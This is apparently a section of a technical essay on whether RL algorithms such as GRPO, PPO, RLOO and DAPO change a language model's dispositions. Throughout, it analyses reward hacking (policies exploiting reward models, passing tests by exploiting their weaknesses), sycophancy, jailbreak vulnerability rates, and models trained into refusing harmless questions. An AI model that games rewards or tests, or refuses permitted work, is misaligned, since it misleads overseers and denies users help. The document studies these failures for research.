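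The episode also shows how a laboratory can miss a change in disposition. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and small trials suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A similar change could go unnoticed if a report on a new algorithm contains only benchmark scores.

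DeepSeek likewise attributes reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, to the reward. The supplementary material of *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. According to DeepSeek, the policy had learned to exploit biases and errors in the reward model. The policy increased the reward, as GRPO trains it to do, and a policy trained with PPO could learn to exploit the same flaws.

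### Changes of style in R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek also reported several changes in how its reasoning models write. It suggested that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages and the reward did not depend on which language the model used.

DeepSeek tested the role of the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on R1's data. It trained the model with and without a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Language consistency declined steadily during training without this reward and remained stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. The experiment is good evidence that a change in reward can prevent language mixing, but it does not test whether another algorithm would have produced more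 or less mixing with the original reward.

R1-Zero usually reasoned as "we" or avoided the first person, whereas R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek chose this style because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational voice, a language model rewrote more examples using theirs as a guide, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on the results. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says it reflects design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

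The clearest change during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was a five- to sevenfold increase in words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

Longer answers are a simpler explanation for at least part of the late spike. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and the average length jumped at the same point. A longer answer can contain more instances of "wait" even if the model reflects no more often per thousand tokens.

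The language, pronouns and pauses for reflection in a model's reasoning are matters of style. They affect how easily people can read the reasoning and how much they trust it, but they don't show whether the model is honest. A model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake, and a model that uses "I" in its reasoning may be no more likely to deceive than one that uses "we".

The software that generates the answers can also change a model's style. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt a job at any time, and *DeepSeek-V4* explains why restarting unfinished answers from scratch would bias training towards short ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of interruption in every 1,000 tokens. A 1,000-token answer then has a 95 percent chance of finishing without a restart, but a 10,000-token answer has only a 60 percent chance, so the policy would learn from too many short answers. DeepSeek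 avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming where the interruption occurred. A developer who changed the algorithm and the generation software together could easily mistake a bias caused by the software for a property of the algorithm.

### DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek's safety tests come closer to measuring a disposition, because they record how often a model gives an unsafe answer. They compare R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built from the same base model. DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese, covering 28 subjects, and translated them into English. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and DeepSeek reports that these classifications matched those of human judges on more than 95 percent of a sample.

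DeepSeek's public service also uses an external filter, which looks for risky keywords and asks DeepSeek-V3 to review the conversations it flags. The filter reduces R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25.2 to 8.5 percent, but it does not change the model itself. The rates of unsafe answers without the filter, in percent, were:

| Questions | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3 | 19.7 |
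| Illegal behaviour | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| Harm to people | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Ethics | 13.1 | 16.9 |
| All questions | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| With added jailbreak instructions | 36.4 | 85.9 |

Jailbreak instructions are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek collected 2,232 of them and combined them at random with its test questions. Adding the instructions roughly doubled V3's rate of unsafe answers and more than tripled R1's.

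DeepSeek trained both models with GRPO, so a switch from PPO cannot explain the difference. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same group-based advantage and form of KL penalty as the R1 report. Much of the rest of the training was different. R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning, went through two stages of reinforcement learning, and was fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples. Its reinforcement learning also used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled examples. Any of these differences might have affected the results.

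Some of the difference depends on whether the judge sees R1's reasoning. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful and copyright-infringing requests where higher scores are safer, V3 scored 67.0 without the filter and R1 scored 35.0. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, R1's score rose to 58.0, so the visible reasoning accounts for 23 of the 32 points between the models. DeepSeek also found that R1 did badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. On the other five public tests, V3 averaged 96.4 and R1 averaged 96.1.

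The gap between V3 and R1 also depends on the languages tested. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave full marks for a safe answer, 80 percent for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe answer. V3 scored 75.3 percent and R1 scored 74.2. Under the same scoring, the Chinese and English results in the table give V3 80.8 percent and R1 73.7, a much larger gap. R1 was therefore not uniformly less safe than V3.

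The jailbreak result is harder to explain. DeepSeek says open models are more vulnerable because people who run their own copies lack its filter. This cannot explain why R1 did so much worse than V3, because V3 is also open and the table's figures exclude the filter for both models. DeepSeek published general benchmark results for R1-Zero and three intermediate versions of R1, but its safety tables include only the finished model. Safety scores for the earlier versions could have shown at which stage the weakness appeared.

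The comparison shows that two models with the same base and the same named algorithm can respond very differently to attempts to misuse them. DeepSeek did not train a version of R1 with PPO, so the comparison does not rule out that the algorithm also matters.

### What a report would need

A developer could attribute a change in disposition to the algorithm if it trained two models from the same starting point, with the same questions, reward, KL penalty and amount of training, but different algorithms. It would also have to test the same dispositions in the starting model and both trained models. Without testing the starting model, the developer could not tell whether a tendency was new.

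DeepSeek trained the same small model on mathematics with PPO and GRPO, and Qwen trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and GSPO. Either company could have tested whether the choice of algorithm changed the model's dispositions for far less than the cost of training. Qwen would also have needed to control for Routing Replay, which its GRPO run used and its GSPO run did not. A finding of no difference might not have held for other kinds of training, since training on mathematics gives a model little opportunity to learn flattery or to practise refusing dangerous requests.

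DeepSeek's safety test gives an idea of how many questions such a comparison requires. With 1,120 questions for each model, the standard error of the difference between unsafe-answer rates of 17.6 and 25.2 percent is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.176 \times 0.824}{1120} + \frac{0.252 \times 0.748}{1120}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The observed difference of 7.6 points is more than four times as large, so chance in the individual answers is unlikely to explain it. A test of this size could usually distinguish differences of about 5 points, but not differences of 1 or 2.

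This calculation covers only the variation between answers. Two runs of the same algorithm may also produce models that behave differently, so a developer would need several runs of each algorithm to show that the algorithms differ by more than repeated runs do.

The result can also depend on when the developer compares the models. If GSPO reaches a given reward in half as many steps as GRPO, then after the same number of steps the GSPO model has progressed further, and it might exploit the reward more for that reason alone. Comparing the models both after the same number of steps and at the same reward would help separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of faster learning.

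## If the algorithms share an optimum, what can the choice between them change?

The laboratories report little about whether an algorithm changes a model's dispositions, but theory can help answer the question. Once a developer has fixed the reward, the reference model and the strength of the KL penalty, one policy is best for every training prompt, and its formula does not depend on the algorithm. Two algorithms that reached this policy would leave the model equally honest, or equally sycophantic, on those prompts. The choice of algorithm can still matter on prompts outside the training data. It can also matter if training stops short of the optimum, if several policies are equally good, or if the algorithm optimizes a different objective.

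### The shared optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y')/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this formula for $R$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

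$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so every other policy does worse. Zeng and colleagues explain that the same formula describes human choices in economics, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes $\pi^*$ as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

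Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula multiplies the probabilities of correct answers by $e^{2} = 7.39$ and leaves those of wrong answers unchanged. The correct answers then have a total weight of 1.48 and the wrong ones 0.80. Dividing by the sum of the two, the optimal policy is correct $1.48 / 2.28 = 65$ percent of the time. A weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ raises this to 97 percent, and a stronger one of $\beta = 2$ lowers it to 29 percent.

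On average, REINFORCE and RLOO follow the gradient of this objective, and so does PPO with λ = 1 before clipping takes effect. They differ in how noisy their estimates are.

### Stopping short of it

Developers usually set $\beta$ far below 0.5. With DeepSeekMath's 0.04, the multiplier is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and the optimal policy in the example is practically always correct. Real models fall well short of that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with $\beta = 0.001$, failed on more than a fifth of its attempts at AIME 2024. The comparison is rough because AIME 2024 was a test, not the model's training set.

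The optimum can also depend on answers that training will never find. If the reference model gives the correct answer once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.04$ gives it almost 99 percent of the time. But training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, and with 16 or 64 attempts per question it would almost certainly never sample this one. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) likewise point out that no policy-gradient method will make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

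If a run ends early, the result depends on how fast the algorithm learns and what it learns first. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows this in a simulation. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Both versions were heading towards 1, but stopping at that point would have produced two different policies.

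### Honest solutions and hacks with equal rewards

Suppose the task is to write code that passes a set of tests. Of the reference model's passing answers, 19 in 20 solve the problem honestly and 1 in 20 exploits a weakness in the tests. For any two answers, the optimum satisfies the condition that Yao and colleagues used, written here as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

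If honest solutions and hacks both earn a reward of 1, the exponential is 1 and the odds of an honest solution over a hack stay at 19 to 1. Hacks still become more common, because more answers pass. If the reference model passes 20 percent of the time, hacks make up 1 percent of its answers. At the optimum, where 65 percent of answers pass, hacks make up 3.2 percent.

This protection depends on the rewards being equal. Suppose a hack earns 0.1 more than an honest solution, perhaps because its shorter code avoids a length penalty. With $\beta = 0.04$, its odds rise by a factor of 12, and hacks make up 39 percent of passing answers. With $\beta = 0.001$, the factor is $e^{100}$, and almost no passing answers are honest. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough gap in reward relative to $\beta$ still concentrates nearly all the probability on one strategy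 if the two policies in the KL divergence are swapped. A KL penalty does leave every answer some probability, which is why *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it prevents collapse, but that probability can be too small for the answer ever to appear.

Without a KL penalty, the reward does not determine the mixture of honest answers and hacks. A policy that always passes the tests is optimal whether its answers are all honest, all hacks or anything in between. This case is common, since DAPO, CISPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all train without the penalty.

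What then fixes the mixture is the path that training takes. As Yao and colleagues showed, each REINFORCE step is only a partial step towards an optimum whose KL penalty is anchored to the current policy. If training reached that optimum exactly in every round, the odds would stay at 19 to 1 throughout. Gradient steps can behave differently. In a toy policy with one weight for each kind of answer, the gradient for each weight is that kind's probability multiplied by its advantage. Honest solutions and hacks have the same advantage, but honest solutions are more common, so their weight grows faster. With exact gradients and very small steps, the results are:

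| | At the start | Exact rounds, at 99% passing | Gradient steps, at 99% passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 19% | 94% | 98.7% |
| Hacks | 1% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Odds | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 | about 360 to 1 |

The two trained policies earn the same reward, but one hacks the tests 18 times as often as the other. If hacks had been the more common way of passing at the start, the gradient steps would have nearly eliminated honest solutions instead. A language model has no separate weight for each kind of answer, so the size of the effect in the table does not carry over to real training.

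*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not change. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Keeping a policy diverse is not always safer, however. If honest solutions and hacks counted as two outcomes here, hacks would rise from one in twenty passing answers to one in two.

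The effect of a KL penalty also depends on what it compares. In the simplified model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a penalty that covers only the split between good and bad answers doesn't affect the mixture among the good ones, which can include both honest solutions and hacks. To keep those two near their original odds, the penalty has to compare the full distributions.

### What GRPO's division optimizes

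So far the objective has been the average reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces it with the arcsine function of the success rate mentioned earlier. Take a question with success probability $p$. Apart from a constant that depends on group size, mean subtraction gives the average update

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

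In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO's average update is therefore

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big), \qquad \text{because} \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}} \cdot \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Davis and Recht show that several algorithms fit this pattern. Each maximizes the average over questions of some increasing function $h(p)$, and the way it computes advantages determines which function. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, also work in the other direction, starting from a chosen function and deriving the advantages that optimize it. The derivative $h'(p)$ is the weight the objective gives to a small gain in the success rate:

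| Method | $h(p)$ | Weight at $p = 0.05$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction, RLOO | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Imitating the average correct answer, many samples | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Dividing by the variance, large groups | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |

GRPO thus gives 2.3 times as much weight to a one-point gain in solve rate on a question the model solves 5 percent of the time as to the same gain on a question it solves half the time. Questions of medium difficulty still produced the largest updates in the earlier toy model, because the solve rate $p$ is harder to move near 0 and 1.

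The arcsine objective is exact only in the limit of large groups. With eight answers per question, GRPO's gradient is 54 percent of its large-group value at $p = 0.05$ and 93 percent at $p = 0.5$, so the weights are about 2.5 and 1.9. With two answers per question, the reweighting disappears. If the two rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. Otherwise the advantages are always +1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales every useful group by the same factor, and the objective is $p$ again. A developer who changes the group size to save computation also changes the objective slightly.

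*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points to another effect of small groups. Only groups with both correct and wrong answers produce an update, and their average success rate can differ from the true rate. For a question with a true success rate of 5 percent, groups of eight that contain both kinds of answer have an average success rate of about 15 percent, so their baseline is too high.

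### When a different objective moves the optimum

For a single question without a KL penalty, replacing $p$ with an increasing function of $p$ does not move the optimum, because both are highest at $p = 1$. Davis and Recht add that the same holds for many questions if the model is expressive enough to answer all of them correctly. The choice of function then affects only how training reaches the optimum.

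The result changes when questions compete for a limited model. Suppose questions of types A and B are equally common, and the model can learn one of two policies:

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average $p$ | Average $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.600 | 1.77 |
| Policy 2 | 99% | 20% | 0.595 | 1.93 |

Mean subtraction favours the first policy, while GRPO with large groups favours the second. If A stands for ordinary questions and B for questions with a false premise, the second policy is a model that answers confidently and rarely objects. The numbers are invented, but they show how a normalization step could change a model's disposition even when the reward stays the same.

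A KL penalty also competes with the reward, so it can make the choice of function matter even for a single question. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO comes to rest if clipping is ignored. They found that its original KL term acts like the divergence with the two policies swapped, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. In the limit of large groups, every answer that the final policy still gives satisfies

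$$\left(1 - \frac{A(y)}{\beta}\right)\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $A(y)$ is the answer's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Applying their analysis to the earlier example, with 20 percent correct at the start and $\beta = 0.5$, gives:

| Advantage | KL term | Correct at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | Standard | 64.9% |
| Mean subtracted | GRPO's original | 65.3% |
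| Divided by standard deviation | GRPO's original | 87.1% |
| Divided by standard deviation | Standard | 100% |

Changing the KL term alone makes little difference in this example, but dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes a large one. The standard deviation shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. At 87 percent correct, the standard deviation is 0.34, so the penalty is only about a third as strong as its nominal value.

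Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division by the standard deviation of rewards and correcting the KL term together restore an optimum of the standard form. DeepSeek-V3.2 made both changes later that year, but it kept the division by answer length, which their analysis leaves out. Like the standard optimum, the original GRPO's fixed point scales the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so it would also keep the ratio of honest solutions to hacks at 19 to 1.

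Other group-based methods deliberately change the objective. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces one whose policy, under certain conditions, ends up giving only the highest-reward answers, even though its formula still includes the reference model.

### Side effects of the weights and the optimizer

*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) expresses ten such methods, including GRPO, GSPO, DAPO and CISPO, as versions of one formula and looks for effects that the reward does not explain.

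The first concerns the words with which all the answers in a group begin. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so with equal weights the pushes on a shared opening cancel. They no longer cancel if the algorithm divides by length. Suppose a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens and three wrong answers of 400 tokens, with advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. Each token of the opening receives

$$\frac{0.75}{100} - 3 \times \frac{0.25}{400} = +0.0056$$

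so training reinforces the opening, although it appeared in the wrong answers too. If the correct answer had 400 tokens and each wrong one 100, the total would be −0.0056, and training would suppress the same words.

Fontana and colleagues call this a systematic bias, but part of it is probably noise. If every opening received the same average push, the pushes would cancel over many groups, for the same reason that a baseline's effect does. The bias lasts only if openings differ in their average push, for instance because one tends to lead to short correct answers and long wrong ones. That opening would become more common even if it did not make the model more accurate, which could shift the model's style. Dr. GRPO avoids this bias by dropping the division by length.

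A shared beginning can also carry useful information. If two of the four answers start with a particular step and one of those two is the only correct answer, the step receives pushes of +0.75 and −0.25. The net push is positive because answers that start with this step succeed more often than average. Sullivan and Koller, in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with one reward per answer is equivalent to a method that scores individual steps. They also report that differences in how many answers share each step can distort these implicit scores and hinder exploration.

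The second effect comes from AdamW, the standard optimizer for these algorithms, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by 10 makes the gradients ten times larger, and AdamW cancels the increase. With a penalty, the scale of the reward matters. In the running example, doubling the reward from 1 to 2 raises the standard optimum from 65 to 93 percent correct. AdamW cannot cancel GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that factor differs from question to question.

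The third effect is that AdamW's momentum weakens clipping. Each update carries over part of the previous ones, typically 90 percent of the accumulated momentum. When a token reaches its clipping limit, its gradient becomes zero, but the momentum keeps moving the policy in the same direction. Clipping therefore limits each batch less tightly than the formula alone would.

Fontana and colleagues suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, because GRPO also works with one update per batch, when clipping is inactive. This is little evidence about runs that reuse a batch or train on older data, where experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Qwen showed that clipping was needed.

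### Estimator or inductive bias?

Davis and Recht treat the choice of algorithm as a matter of convenience. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to asking whether logistic or hinge loss is better for training a classifier. The two losses penalize errors differently but produce comparable classifiers with enough data. Which works better varies by task. They see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself. If they are right, developers can choose an algorithm for its cost and stability, and the data, the reward and the reference model will determine the model's dispositions.

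The opposing view is that the algorithm introduces an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Fontana and colleagues argue that weighting, regularization and importance ratios often determine what these methods optimize more than the reward does. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure any disposition, but the calculation with honest solutions and hacks shows that such a bias is possible.

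The comparison with classifiers can also support this view. If one straight line separates two classes of training examples, many others usually do too, and they classify some new examples differently. Similarly, the formula for the optimal policy covers only the training prompts. Two networks can give the same answers to all of these and still respond differently to a new prompt that reveals their dispositions, such as a request for praise of a bad plan.

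How much the choice of algorithm can change depends on the rest of the training regime. If the KL penalty is substantial and the run comes close to convergence, Davis and Recht's view should be nearly right for the training prompts, provided that the algorithm optimizes the standard objective. But many reasoning models are trained with little or no penalty, on pass-or-fail rewards that very different answers can earn, so the reward determines much less of what the model learns. Even then, the theory does not predict that one algorithm will make models more honest than another. In the toy calculation, the gradient steps made initially rare hacks rarer, but the same steps would have made hacks dominant if they had started out common.

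## Do side-by-side experiments find different behaviour under different algorithms?

In side-by-side experiments, models learned at different speeds under different algorithms. In one study, they also differed in how far they had learned to hack their reward by the end of a short run. Most experiments measured only accuracy, and the differences in accuracy were small or inconsistent across studies. The only study of a disposition, racial bias, included just one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

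### Speed and final score

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. For one part of the study they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems with six algorithms, using the same software and reward, eight answers per question and no KL penalty. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how many problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO's result in this comparison comes from step 150, and they also measured it after longer training. The results, in percent, were:

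| Model | Training problems, one attempt | Test problems, one attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| GRPO | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
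| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The length of training mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. On the training problems, the best algorithm scored 7.0 points higher than the worst, but GRPO gained 16.4 points from training three times as long. On the test problems, the six algorithms scored within 4.3 points of one another, and the longest GRPO run matched the best of them.

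No algorithm clearly extended the range of problems the model could solve. With 256 attempts, the best of the six beat the base model's success rate by 0.6 points, while 300 extra steps of GRPO lowered the rate by 4.4 points. A small KL penalty ($\beta$ of 0.001) left GRPO's single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced its success rate over 128 attempts, so a setting outside the algorithm also affected the range of problems solved.

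Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of data. DAPO discards groups whose answers all earn the same reward, and Yue and colleagues report that it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that discarding these groups added about 25 percent to computing time without improving accuracy, whereas ByteDance had seen a clear gain from it. The paper also reports that models trained with DAPO wrote longer answers than those trained with GRPO, and attributes this to the equal weight DAPO gives every token.

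The ranking of PPO and GRPO changes between studies. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a project called Logic-RL found PPO clearly ahead of both REINFORCE++ and GRPO, with GRPO last. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found the opposite when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to call software tools in response to Spanish requests. Models often choose the right tool but fill in its details in English, so the reward scored the language of each detail. With this reward, PPO got 58.4 percent of calls fully right and GRPO 66.9 percent. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives different figures for what appears to be the same setup:

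| Comparison | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, best checkpoint | 58.4 | 66.9 |
| Test of token weights, best checkpoint | 45.4 | 55.3 |
| Stability analysis | 58.4 | 55.3 |
| Fixed training budget, more familiar tools | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Fixed training budget, mostly new tools | 37.8 | 42.7 |

These conflicts make the 8.5-point gap in the main comparison unreliable. GRPO also led in both fixed-budget tests, but by smaller margins. The percentages for familiar tools are consistent with a test set of 235 requests, so a 3-point lead there is about seven requests. Checkpoint choice had a far larger effect on supervised fine-tuning, which scored 40.4 percent after a fixed amount of training and 67.4 percent at its best checkpoint.

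A reward that works with one algorithm may fail with another. When Chauhan and colleagues tripled the weight in the reward of the tokens that fill in a tool's details, PPO's score fell from 45.4 to 25.9 percent, while GRPO's stayed at about 56 percent. They attribute the drop to PPO normalizing advantages over a whole batch of unrelated prompts.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 algorithms and reports that their ranking reverses with model size. The comparison across sizes covers only eight of them, and the three reinforcement-learning algorithms ran only on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The reversal occurs among supervised fine-tuning and methods that learn from recorded comparisons. One of these methods, SimPO, ranked last among them at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, scoring 38.7 and 85.8 percent on grade-school mathematics.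 Formatting explains part of the change, because the test rejected correct answers in the wrong format and the larger SimPO model formatted its answers unusually well.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the model scored 31.2 percent before training, 58.0 after training with a version of GRPO, 39.6 with GSPO and 5.2 with CISPO. MiniMax had trained a far larger model successfully with CISPO, so CISPO's low score here probably reflects Li's implementation or settings. Models trained with five methods differed by 19.3 points on the mathematics used in training but by only 0.54 points on harder competition problems, so the larger gap is not evidence that the methods gave the models different dispositions.

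### A reward for one refusal phrase

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of reward hacking. The study used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which read both images and text. Each model first learned from examples, then trained for two passes through 500 questions, some harmless and some risky, with a deliberately bad reward. Whatever the question, the model earned 5 points for the exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and −1 for anything else.

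An appendix gives a slightly different rule, in which other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and any answer longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. A helpful answer of 65 words therefore scored −6, so the reward favoured short answers as well as refusals.

A much larger model judged the answers. It counted refusing a harmless question as hacking, for example, but not rightly refusing a risky one. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48 and 53 percent at the three model sizes, and RLOO's was 67 to 68 percent. DAPO's fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 percent at 4 billion and 45.5 percent at 8 billion.

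Yao and colleagues explain GRPO's lower rate by its division by the standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards, while RLOO passes them on at full strength. The arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose one answer in a group of eight, the size used in the study, contains the exact phrase and the other seven earn −1:

| | Exact phrase | Each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +5 | −1 |
| RLOO advantage | +6 | −0.86 |
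| GRPO advantage | +2.65 | −0.38 |

RLOO's training signal is 2.3 times as strong in this group, and 3.4 times as strong once half the answers contain the phrase. AdamW cannot fully cancel this difference, because the ratio varies from group to group. The RLOO run also differed in putting the KL penalty into the reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the division.

The explanation for DAPO is weaker. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they say help larger models stay diverse. But their settings list only DAPO's loss formula and a single clipping range of 0.2, so if the list is complete, they didn't use separate limits.

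In the same study, the choice of reward also affected the hacking rate. Separate GRPO runs used less extreme rewards, the first of which scored mainly whether the model refused. Adding a comparison with a reference answer, along with smaller scores for refusing, cut the hacking rate from 42.6 to 25.5 percent at 2 billion parameters and from 18.3 to 11.9 percent at 32 billion. Yao and colleagues compared the algorithms only under the extreme reward, so their advice to prefer GRPO whenever a reward may be unreliable goes beyond what they tested.

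### Equal steps or equal reward?

At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. Because using the refusal phrase raised the reward, a model with a higher reward had probably also learned to refuse more. GRPO may have hacked the reward less only because it had made less progress when training stopped.

To see how misleading this can be, suppose two algorithms change a model in exactly the same way, but one is twice as fast. The model starts by giving the phrase 2 percent of the time. Each step adds 0.02 to the log-odds of the phrase under the slow algorithm and 0.04 under the fast one:

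| Steps | Phrase rate, slow algorithm | Phrase rate, fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 75 | 8% | 29% |
| 150 | 29% | 89% |
| 300 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 600 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The slow algorithm takes 300 steps to produce the same model that the fast one produces in 150. A comparison after 150 steps finds a gap of 60 points, which makes the slow algorithm look much safer, but the gap has disappeared after 600 steps.

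Theory suggests that the real runs were also heading towards the same policy, one that refuses practically everything. Yao and colleagues set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, and the exact phrase earned at least 6 points more than an ordinary answer. Under the standard objective, the best policy therefore multiplies the odds of the phrase by at least $e^{6/0.04} = e^{150}$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not prevent this. The algorithms could take different paths to that policy, as the toy calculation with honest solutions and hacks showed, but a KL penalty this weak would not have stopped any of the three from reaching it.

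RLOO's results look like those of a model that already gave the phrase in nearly every answer. Its hacking rate barely changed with size, which would fit if about two thirds of the test questions deserved a proper answer. That proportion is my guess, as the paper does not report it. RLOO's answers to harmless questions were worse than the starting model's 79.5 percent of the time at 2 billion parameters and 86.1 percent at 8 billion. This would also fit a model stuck on one phrase, because the same phrase compares less well with the answers of a better starting model.

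DAPO's improvement with model size could mean that larger models resist the hack under DAPO or that they learn it more slowly. Reward curves for the larger models would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison of learning speed covers only the smallest model.

A better test would save checkpoints throughout each run and compare those with the same average reward. This could reveal a difference even when the reward is so closely tied to refusals. Suppose half the test questions are risky, and two models each give the exact phrase half the time and a short ordinary answer otherwise, so both average 2 points. If one refuses only the risky questions while the other refuses at random, the first has a hacking rate of zero, but a quarter of all the second model's answers are unjustified refusals. A consistent difference like this would show that the algorithm affects what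 the model learns as well as how fast.

Comparing the algorithms after equal numbers of steps is still useful to a developer with a fixed budget. But if speed fully explains the difference, stopping RLOO earlier or lowering its learning rate would protect the model just as well as switching to GRPO.

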